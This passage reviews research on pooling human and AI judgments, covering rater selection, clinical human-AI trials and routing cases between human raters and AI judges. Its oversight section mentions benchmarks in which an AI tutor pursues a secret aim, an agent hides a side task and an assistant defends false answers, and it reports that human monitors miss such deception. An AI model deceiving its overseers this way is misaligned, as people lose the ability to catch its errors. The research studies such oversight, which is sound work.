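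Olsson and Loveday (2015) report in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* that the 2014 paper recommends averaging the top five raters. According to Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the researchers ranked economists on their previous five quarters and found that the ten best were more accurate together than the whole panel. Soll says the method is meant for pools of perhaps 30 to 100 people, so it may offer little to a clinic with three radiologists.

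Longer records are not always better for choosing raters. Olsson and Loveday tested selection methods on American and European economic forecasts, in 30 combinations of indicator, period, region and forecasting horizon. Ranking people on the latest quarter or the latest four gave a squared error 16% below the whole panel's. The advantage fell to 9% with eight quarters and disappeared with the entire record. A forecaster's skill may change with the economy, which would make old results a poor guide. A radiologist's skill at reading the same kind of image is probably steadier.

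Accuracy alone may also be the wrong basis for selection, since two excellent judges who make the same mistakes add little to each other. Olsson and Loveday got their best results by starting with the whole panel and repeatedly dropping the forecaster whose removal most improved the average. This left about ten people and cut the squared error by 26%. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen similarly rank people by how much worse the crowd does without them. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events, weighting by this measure beat both equal weighting and weighting by individual accuracy.

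Selecting voters can improve yes/no votes too. In the earlier group of five independent voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right 87.7% of the time. Dropping two of the 0.6 voters raises that to 91.8%, which is better than the 90% that either strong voter achieves alone.

### When to drop the weaker raters

Dropping raters makes sense only if they are weak enough to harm the vote and the test is long enough to show it. This table assumes a best rater who is right 85% of the time and two equally accurate colleagues, all erring independently. The last column gives the number of cases needed to cut the chance of ranking one of those colleagues above the best rater to 5%:

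| Colleagues' accuracy | Gap | Majority's accuracy | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points | 91.2% | About 310 |
| 75% | 10 points | 88.1% | About 85 |
| 70% | 15 points | 84.7% | About 40 |
| 65% | 20 points | 80.9% | About 25 |

When raters' errors are independent, a fairly short test can detect an accuracy gap large enough to make the best rater more accurate than the group's vote. The gaps that are hardest to detect are small enough that the vote is more accurate anyway.

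A measured gap is partly luck, so a rule needs some margin. Two raters who are both truly right 80% of the time will differ by chance with a standard deviation of 8 points on 50 cases, 5.7 on 100 and 4 on 200. A reasonable rule for a small group that votes with equal weights is therefore:

- With fewer than 50 test cases each, keep everyone.
- With 50 cases, drop raters who trail the best by 20 points or more.
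- With 100 cases, drop those who trail by 15 points or more.
- With 200 cases, a 10-point gap is probably real, but drop those raters only if the vote does better without them on fresh cases.

The last step matters because real raters share errors, so the vote may lose to the best rater at smaller accuracy gaps than those in the table. With a few hundred cases, weighting raters by their log-odds of being correct is an alternative to dropping any of them, but these weights also need correcting for shared errors.

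*Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, presents a formal test for when to stop weighting judges equally in an average of numbers. The test keeps the plain average unless the judges' records would be very unlikely if the plain average were truly better. In European Central Bank surveys, about 32 past forecasts per person were enough to trust optimal weights for inflation, and about 48 were usually enough for unemployment.

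Their simulations with five judges suggest more caution. The test was most reliable for four of the eight weighting methods they tried, including one that averages only the top three judges. With 32 past judgments from each judge, even for those four methods, it detected only 53% of the cases in which abandoning equal weights would have helped. It detected 83% with 64 judgments and 99% with 128. When the plain average was better, the test wrongly rejected it 7.5% of the time with 32 judgments, 8.7% with 64 and 4.6% with 128. For the other four methods, the wrong rejection rate was 27% with 32 judgments and 91% with 128. With long records, though, the plain average was rarely better than these methods, because they typically produced equal weights when equal weights were best.

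## Experiments that combine human and AI decisions

Testing a radiologist on a few hundred cases takes weeks, but an AI system can read the same cases in minutes. When one of two raters is an AI, a hospital can therefore often find out beforehand which is more accurate and use that one. Combining them is worthwhile only if the combination is more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity.

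### People who decide after seeing an AI's answer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 separate results.

Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured errors or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues put these results on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a small correction for studies with few people. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points below the benchmark.

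| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In experiments that combined human and AI decisions, people did considerably better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It outperformed both only where people alone outperformed the AI. Even there, the comparison was with the average participant, who is easier to outperform than the best one.

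These averages are a poor guide to any particular task, because chance explains only about 2% of the variation between results. The average g was −0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and +0.19 for tasks that involved writing or creating something, but there were so few creative tasks that the gain could be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%.

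A rough calculation shows how differently people used the AI's advice in the two tasks. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, exactly one of them would be right on 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. To reach the combined scores, people must have answered correctly on about 60% of those reviews and 86% of those birds. Always following the AI would have given the right answer on 69% of those reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

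In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. These experiments therefore mostly tested how people use advice, and they don't show how well a pooling rule would combine two independent answers. Where the AI was stronger, always adopting its answer would have given a g of exactly zero. The −0.54 measures the loss from letting people depart from that rule, but it doesn't show whether their own answers contained useful information.

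Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same papers and offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with a gain over the better of the human or the AI alone when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with a loss when they didn't. Without that feedback, people can't learn when a convincing explanation is wrong. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that feedback caused the gain.

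Most of these experiments also predate frontier language models, and many used simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The sizes of the effects may not apply to current systems. But as AI becomes stronger than humans at more tasks, the experiments in which it was already stronger become more relevant.

### When overruling the AI pays off

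Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out how a person must use an AI's advice to be more accurate than either the AI or the person alone. The person answers a yes/no question, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the advice can affect accuracy only when the two disagree. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right.

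Compared with always following the AI, a person gains a case by keeping a right answer against wrong advice and loses one by keeping a wrong answer against right advice. Compared with ignoring the AI, a person gains by adopting its right answers and loses by adopting its wrong ones. The combination therefore beats both sides if two conditions hold:

- right answers kept > wrong answers kept
- right answers adopted > wrong answers adopted

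If the AI is more accurate than the person, meeting the first condition guarantees the second. Someone working with a more accurate AI therefore has to be right more often than wrong when overruling it.

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions in seven studies of clinicians, who all gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The last two columns of this table, calculated from their counts, show what clinicians did when only one side was right:

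| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Adopted the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
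| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |

The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in the first three studies, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. It did worse than the AI alone in the other four, where the AI was 3 to 11 points more accurate than people. Similar accuracy was not enough to ensure a gain, since the gap was about four points for both colorectal lesions and knee MRI, but only the colorectal combination beat its more accurate member.

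Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures were less accurate than the AI because they kept most of their wrong answers. In the knee study, the AI was right on 284 occasions when the radiologist was wrong, and the radiologist rejected its answer on 238 of them. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI makes people rely on it too heavily and stop correcting its mistakes. But clinicians in all four studies kept their right answers at least 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, so they were not deferring too much. The weaker members of human pairs also gave their stronger partners too little weight.

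A stronger AI makes the first condition harder to meet even if people's behaviour doesn't change, because people have fewer AI mistakes to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake. The knee radiologists had 223 chances to overrule the AI correctly and 284 to overrule it wrongly. To beat the AI, they had to keep their own right answers at least 1.27 times as often as their wrong ones. They kept 91% of the right ones and 84% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.08.

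The knee radiologists reached 77% accuracy and the spinal specialists 88%, both well below the oracle ceiling, which was about 95% in each study. The oracle ceiling is the share of cases in which the human, the AI or both were right, and so the accuracy someone would reach by always choosing a correct source when there was one.

The seven studies are weaker evidence than seven separate tests. Three drew on the same group of 274 medical professionals, and five used a simulated AI. The spinal study, which had the largest gain, involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. People who give their own diagnosis first may be reluctant to change it, so they might defer more to a system that shows its answer first.

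### Advice that signals when it may be wrong

People could choose better between their own answer and the AI's if the AI's confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that such an AI can be a better adviser than a more accurate one. The paper measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 50% means that confidence is useless for telling them apart.

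Suppose a person has a 70% chance of being right on every question and follows an AI only when the AI's confidence indicates that it is more likely than the person to be right. One AI is right 80% of the time, but its confidence is a weak guide to whether it is right, with a value of 60%. By Li and Steyvers' formula, the person and this AI together are right 80.2% of the time, hardly better than the AI alone. Another AI is right only 75% of the time, but its confidence has a value of 85%. Together, the person and this AI are right 83.4% of the time.

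This calculation assumes that people know exactly when to switch. Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of moving dot was most common. Participants made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more informative. In the meta-analysis, displaying confidence made little difference on average, which suggests that the benefit depends on whether the confidence is informative and whether people act on it.

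### Trials with language models

Two randomized trials tested newer systems with physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model, which Margondai and colleagues identify as GPT-4, scored 16 points higher on its own than the physicians who worked without it.

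*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians. In the groups that used AI, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

Random assignment makes these trials good evidence about whether AI helps physicians. The second procedure clearly helped them. Neither trial found that physicians improved on the AI, although the difference between the physicians and the AI in the second trial was small enough to be due to chance.

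### Pooling independent diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses from physicians and language models without asking anyone to take advice. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had submitted more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for every case. The researchers then simulated groups that combined up to five physicians with either one model or all five.

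The researchers' pooling rule scores each diagnosis by dividing a source's weight by the diagnosis's rank on that source's list, then adds up the diagnosis's scores from all sources. More accurate sources get larger weights. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest. All physicians shared one weight because many had diagnosed too few cases to have their own.

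Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5 and a physician a weight of 1. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and the physician ranks the clot first. Pneumonia scores 1.5 and the clot scores 1.5/2 + 1 = 1.75, so the clot wins. If the physician had named a disease that wasn't on the model's list, it would have scored 1 and come second to pneumonia. The weaker source can therefore change the group's answer when its first choice is also high on the stronger source's list. This can't happen with two yes/no votes, because the best weights follow the more accurate voter.

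Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one physician to a model still improved accuracy for all five, including the best, and adding more physicians improved it further. The gain was largest for the worst model and smallest for the best.

Physicians helped because they often recognised diseases that the models missed. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those. The model with the fewest misses listed the correct diagnosis in 66% of cases, and the figures imply that either it or a physician did so in about 76%. A physician and a model also seldom put the same wrong disease first, so their mistakes rarely reinforced each other, whereas two models made the same mistake more often.

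Unequal weights usually improved the results, but equally weighted groups still generally beat individual models and physicians. Similar competence may therefore matter less for open-ended questions than for yes/no votes, because two wrong answers to an open-ended question are unlikely to match.

However, this study didn't test a very large gap in accuracy between physicians and models. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, which is within the range of the models' miss rates. Newer models may miss far fewer, and a group could improve on a model that misses only 5% by at most five percentage points. Zöller and colleagues also warn that the platform's editors may have favoured educational cases over routine ones, so the improvement in a real clinic would probably be smaller. Because the groups were simulated, the study also can't show whether a doctor would accept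 a group's diagnosis.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI's answer can improve a pooled result and still mislead a person who sees it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) explain this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, using a model in which a person and an AI estimate the same quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

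An ideal decision-maker knows the overlap and allows for it, so seeing the AI's estimate never makes this person less accurate. Real people may treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own and so count the shared clues twice. Their expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λa/T², with T = c + h + a.

Here h and a measure how much information the person and the AI have, and c measures what everyone knows beforehand. Each is a precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. The first term is what the error would be if no clues overlapped, and the second is the error that the overlap adds.

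If less than half of the AI's clues overlap, its estimate helps even someone who ignores the overlap. Above one half, a weak AI makes that person less accurate. This table gives expected squared errors when two thirds of the AI's clues overlap and c and h are both 1:

| AI's information (person's = 1) | Person alone | AI alone | Person who counts clues twice | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
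| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

In this example, a person who ignores the overlap beats both the AI and their own unaided judgment only if the AI has between 0.67 and 1.11 times as much information as they do. This is another case where the two must be similarly competent, even though the decision isn't made by voting. Once the overlap passes 75%, this person can't beat both, however good the AI is. The ideal combination beats both in every row, but the gain is tiny when the AI is strong.

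Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. Margondai and colleagues describe a radiology experiment in which AI predictions failed to improve average performance because radiologists treated them as independent of their own reading. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which this model leaves out. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies also gave the AI too little weight, so double counting is probably only part of the problem.

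### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

A decision-maker may also be unsure how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, look for rules that improve on a human forecast whatever the AI's accuracy, as long as the AI is at least slightly informative. They prove that such a rule exists if the human's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated or uncorrelated. If the errors are positively correlated, such a rule requires a more informative AI or a less reliable human.

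They then compared human forecasts with GPT-5's on two sets of questions. On ForecastBench, which covers future events and economic or other time series, the correlation between their errors was 0.963, and adding GPT-5 to the human forecasts left the squared error at 0.154. In the second set, forecasters predicted the size of each effect in 43 social science experiments. The correlation there was 0.216, and adding GPT-5 reduced the squared error by about 3%, from 0.00524 to 0.00510.

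Byun and Wilder also tried to make GPT-5 err differently, for example by asking it to argue against the obvious view. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation, on the social science questions, where the contrarian instruction cut the error by about 6%. Prompting alone therefore seems an unreliable way to get a second opinion with different errors.

The rule is deliberately cautious, so these small gains understate what someone who knew the AI's accuracy could achieve. On the social science questions, GPT-5's typical error was about 1.7 times the human forecasters'. If neither side tended to guess too high or too low, the earlier formula for weighted averages suggests giving GPT-5 about a fifth of the weight, which would cut the squared error of the original human forecasts by about 14%. Byun and Wilder corrected those forecasts for systematic errors before adding GPT-5, and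 this correction alone halved the squared error.

The ForecastBench result needs some caution. Before correction, the squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for GPT-5's. If outcomes are coded as 0 or 1, both are worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would score. The two sets of forecasts may therefore share some unusual error, and better forecasters' errors might overlap less with an AI's.

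### AI as a second reader in breast screening

Breast screening allows a direct comparison of human and AI pooling, because a European programme that already uses two radiologists could keep both, replace one with an AI or rely on the AI alone. As an example of AI research in this field, Zöller and colleagues cite a prospective, paired-reader, non-inferiority study in Sweden by Dembrower and colleagues (2023).

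A prospective study follows women as they come for screening, so cancer is as rare as it is in practice, unlike in the test sets that radiologists read for Wolf and colleagues. In a paired-reader study, different readers judge the same women's mammograms, so differences in results between arrangements of readers can't come from differences between patients. A non-inferiority test checks whether a new arrangement is worse than the current one by more than a preset margin. An AI and one radiologist could pass that test against two radiologists without beating the AI alone, so passing it is not evidence of complementarity.

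If a programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, the pair always finds at least as many cancers as its better member, so almost any second reader looks useful when only the cancers found are counted. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both perform like the average radiologist in Wolf and colleagues' data, catching 76.2% of cancers and recalling 33.6% of healthy women. If their errors are independent, recalling every woman whom either one flags catches 94% of cancers but also recalls 56% of healthy women. Studies therefore have to report false alarms as well, and a programme needs a way to settle disagreements before it recalls anyone.

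Requiring both the human and the AI to flag a patient reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, where the human and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The chance of disease rises from 6.5% after one positive reading to 83% after two independent ones, but requiring both would catch only 49% of cases.

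Some cancers are missed by every reader, and women whom nobody flags usually have no further tests, so a paired study needs years of follow-up to count these cases. A randomized trial that assigned women to different arrangements could also show how radiologists change their behaviour when an AI does part of the work, but it would have to be very large. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, a trial arm of 10,000 women would include only about 50 cases, and an arrangement that caught 10% more of them would find at most five extra.

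The order of the readings also matters. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The errors were deliberate, so these figures show how far wrong advice can mislead radiologists, not how often they would be misled in practice. A programme that wants two independent readings should still have the radiologist record a decision before seeing the AI's.

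## Human raters and AI judges assessing AI outputs

A developer that wants to check AI-written answers can ask people, ask an AI judge, or divide the cases between them, which is a form of routing. A vote with fixed weights gives each rater the same weight on every case, but routing can use the weaker rater's answers only on the cases where that rater does better. Most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed tested advice, but three studies of AI oversight tested routing directly.

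### Sending people the cases the AI is least sure of

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and rated the sentence. They ran the judge 50 times on each sentence and used the most common rating. The judge's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this rating. Separately, 475 people hired online rated the same sentences, giving each one five or six ratings on average.

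The AI judge was 87.7% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the people's majority vote. Choosing between them at random when they disagreed would have lowered accuracy to about 84%. The researchers instead kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's vote for the other 280 sentences, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

| AI judge's confidence | Sentences | People's vote | AI judge |
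|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 82.2% | 92.4% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| All | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right about 200 times and the AI about 169 times. Using the people's answers on these sentences added roughly 30 correct answers, or 1.6% of the total, which is the whole difference between 87.7% and 89.3%.

The AI's accuracy dropped by 32 points on the sentences it was unsure of, while people's dropped by only 11. So the AI was more accurate on most sentences, people were more accurate on the rest, and routing sent each set to whichever was more accurate.

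The researchers picked 0.62 from the thresholds that scored best on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little. But a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). A possible bias is harder to rule out, because human raters set the correct answers and the hired raters may share some of their habits.

### Evidence without a verdict

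Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI judge could help people with the sentences where its confidence was low. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and a tenth worked without help. Showing the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict was the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences.

When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Another group saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", which neither helped nor harmed them.

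A further round collected enough ratings from people with evidence to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing reached 91.3% overall.

Some of that improvement may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later wave, unassisted individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start, and routing with their votes reached 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped these raters, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. The nine groups and the unassisted group worked at the same time, though, so the evidence probably did help people who were newer to the task. But a developer would need to keep checking whether it still helped.

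### The same idea on more varied tasks

Fact-checking with a search engine suits people fairly well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 20 times on each question and collected three to five human answers to each from a pool of 420 people hired online. They dropped one source because the AI got 98.3% of it right, used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules, and tested the rules on the other 952.

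| Task | People's vote | AI | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to find on the web (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Tutor with a secret aim (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
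| Agent with a secret side task (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Assistant defending false answers (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions. Three were web searches, the task most like the one Jain and colleagues used, and one was a science question. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it can't show whether the gain is real.

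A larger gain was possible, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of about 78%, the oracle ceiling. But those questions were hard to identify. On 122 test questions where the AI was especially unsure, the people's vote was right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%. The AI's confidence was mostly low on questions that were hard for people too, whereas in the fact-checking study people were still fairly reliable on the sentences where its confidence was low.

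On the three deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its answers were right. Li and Steyvers measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, and found about 80% across the wider benchmark but about 50%, or chance, for deception. As a result, routing gained nothing on Hidden Agenda, even though people and the AI were almost equally accurate and often made different mistakes. People were better at noticing social manipulation, and the AI was better at noticing technical threats.

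Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI break each question into smaller ones. People answered those the AI was unsure of, and the AI assembled the final answer. The method helped with web searches and long texts but failed on all 17 deception cases in the low-confidence test set. In those cases, the smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

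### Similar accuracy, little gain

Shi and colleagues studied raters and AI models that were much closer in accuracy. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, about topics such as cultural facts, deceptive AI messages and whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous request. Three people out of a pool of 416 answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

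This similarity comes partly from how they chose the questions. They excluded datasets on which a screening model scored above 70%, since a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. The result therefore applies to hard cases rather than to AI oversight in general.

Only the committee was right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. At least one of them was right on 78.0%, the oracle ceiling, which would have been 87% if their errors had been independent. People still complemented Sonnet better than another AI did. On the questions held back for testing, people were slightly less accurate than Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The correlation between errors was about 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for the two models.

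The researchers tried several confidence measures and routing rules with each pairing of people and model, which gave 260 combinations across the datasets. On average, routing scored 0.3 points below the better single source. This average favours routing by using whichever rule did best on the test questions, but it also disadvantages routing by comparing it with the better source in each dataset, which a developer might not know beforehand. Routing did help slightly in some cases. For example, one simple rule used the committee's answer if the three people agreed with one another more than Sonnet's five attempts did. Over all 3,163 test questions, this raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, a statistically reliable gain. Perfect routing would have added about 12 points.

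Confidence was often misleading or unhelpful in choosing between human and AI answers. In 39 cases involving dangerous robot requests, the committee was right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer because ties went to the AI. A rule based on Gemini's confidence alone sent only 54 of the 3,163 questions to people. Another rule, fitted to the confidence of both people and the AI, never used people's answers when the AI was Gemini, although people were right on 418 questions that Gemini got wrong.

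### How good the routing has to be

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| AI's lead | 7.1 points | 19.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Routing against the better source | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The fact-checking study found a gain despite a seven-point gap in accuracy, while Shi and colleagues found almost none with a gap of less than three points. When a developer can route cases, similar overall accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain, though it does affect how good the routing has to be.

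Let u be the share of cases that only the people get right, and v the share that only the AI gets right. A router starts from the AI's answers and switches some cases to people. If it switches a fraction s of the first kind and a fraction t of the second, it changes accuracy by

su − tv.

The router therefore beats the AI only if

s/t > v/u.

The difference v − u is the AI's lead in overall accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' data, v/u was 15.5/12.7, or about 1.2, so a router had to be only slightly more likely to switch a case when people were right than when the AI was right. In Xu and colleagues' data, the accuracies imply a ratio of about 3.1. Clinicians who overrule a more accurate AI have to meet the same condition as the router.

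As AI judges become more accurate, it gets harder to improve on them by routing some cases to people. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of every 100 cases and people are right in 80, including three of the five the AI misses. A router that always chose the right answer when either had it would reach the oracle ceiling of 98%, correcting more than half of the AI's errors. But people would also be wrong in 18 of the cases the AI gets right. To beat the AI alone, the router would have to switch to the human answer in the three useful cases at more than six times the rate it does in the 18 harmful ones.

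A router can also use the content of a question instead of confidence. Shi and colleagues had an AI read each question and decide whether people or an AI should answer it, using rules based on the strengths Xu and colleagues had observed. This approach scored about one point lower on average than the AI alone, so the patterns from one set of tasks did not carry over to another.

Some features of the answers were more informative than confidence. One dataset gave several possible answers to a question about a culture, and raters had to mark each one true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, and the reverse happened on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on only 20 questions, and the reverse happened on 133. Sending people every question on which Sonnet had marked several answers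 true would have raised accuracy by about six percentage points (73 of 1,227 questions), compared with 1.5 points for the best rule based on confidence.

That rule comes from looking at the results, so it needs testing on new questions. It may not require people, because about 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer, and telling Sonnet this might have fixed many of the same errors.

A similar pattern appeared with the robots. On one class of requests, when people refused and Sonnet agreed to act, people were right 48 times and Sonnet 15 times. Following whichever of them refused would have worked well for these requests. With Gemini instead of Sonnet, the count was only 20 to 14, so a developer would have to work out such rules again for each new model.

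### Assistance that spreads the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | No help | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
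| Committee's accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Committee's accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, the committees were two percentage points more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of its errors. The share of questions that people got right and Gemini got wrong fell from 13.2% to about 8%. Even perfect routing, which sends each question to whichever of the two would get it right, would then reach only about 71% accuracy, down from 76.6%. People's ratings can therefore become more accurate overall but less useful for catching an AI's mistakes.

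In one example, a user asked whether music could harm hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. Both AI assistants objected to the mention of the film, apparently because they could not see the earlier conversation. All six raters who saw the assistants' output chose the other reply.

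The raters in each condition came from separate studies, and the researchers could not establish that people had entered them at random, so some of the difference might come from who took part. But the drop is large, and it appeared with both kinds of help. It also fits the fact-checking study, where seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people worse on the sentences it had got wrong. Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers, which raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically uncertain 5.3 points where it was wrong.

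As in breast screening, it is therefore safer to collect some human ratings before anyone sees the AI's answer. If people need help, the fact-checking results support giving them sources to check without the AI's verdict, at least for raters new to the task.

### Routing between AI judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so a developer might prefer to send uncertain cases to a second AI judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on 5,003 judgments of whether a text met a particular criterion, in tasks such as assessing an essay's grammar or a chatbot's medical advice. The first judge was a cheap model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. It passed its least certain cases to an ordinary language model.

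This gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible threshold for each set of cases. The errors overlapped too much for a larger gain. When one of the cheap models was wrong and highly confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive language models repeated the errors.

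Some of these shared errors may come from a difference in standards. The AI judges gave lower marks than the human raters on most of the graded scales, which could happen if people followed unwritten conventions. An AI judge that applies the wrong standard is still a problem for a developer who wants to know what people think, and checking it against a second AI with the same standard won't reveal the problem.

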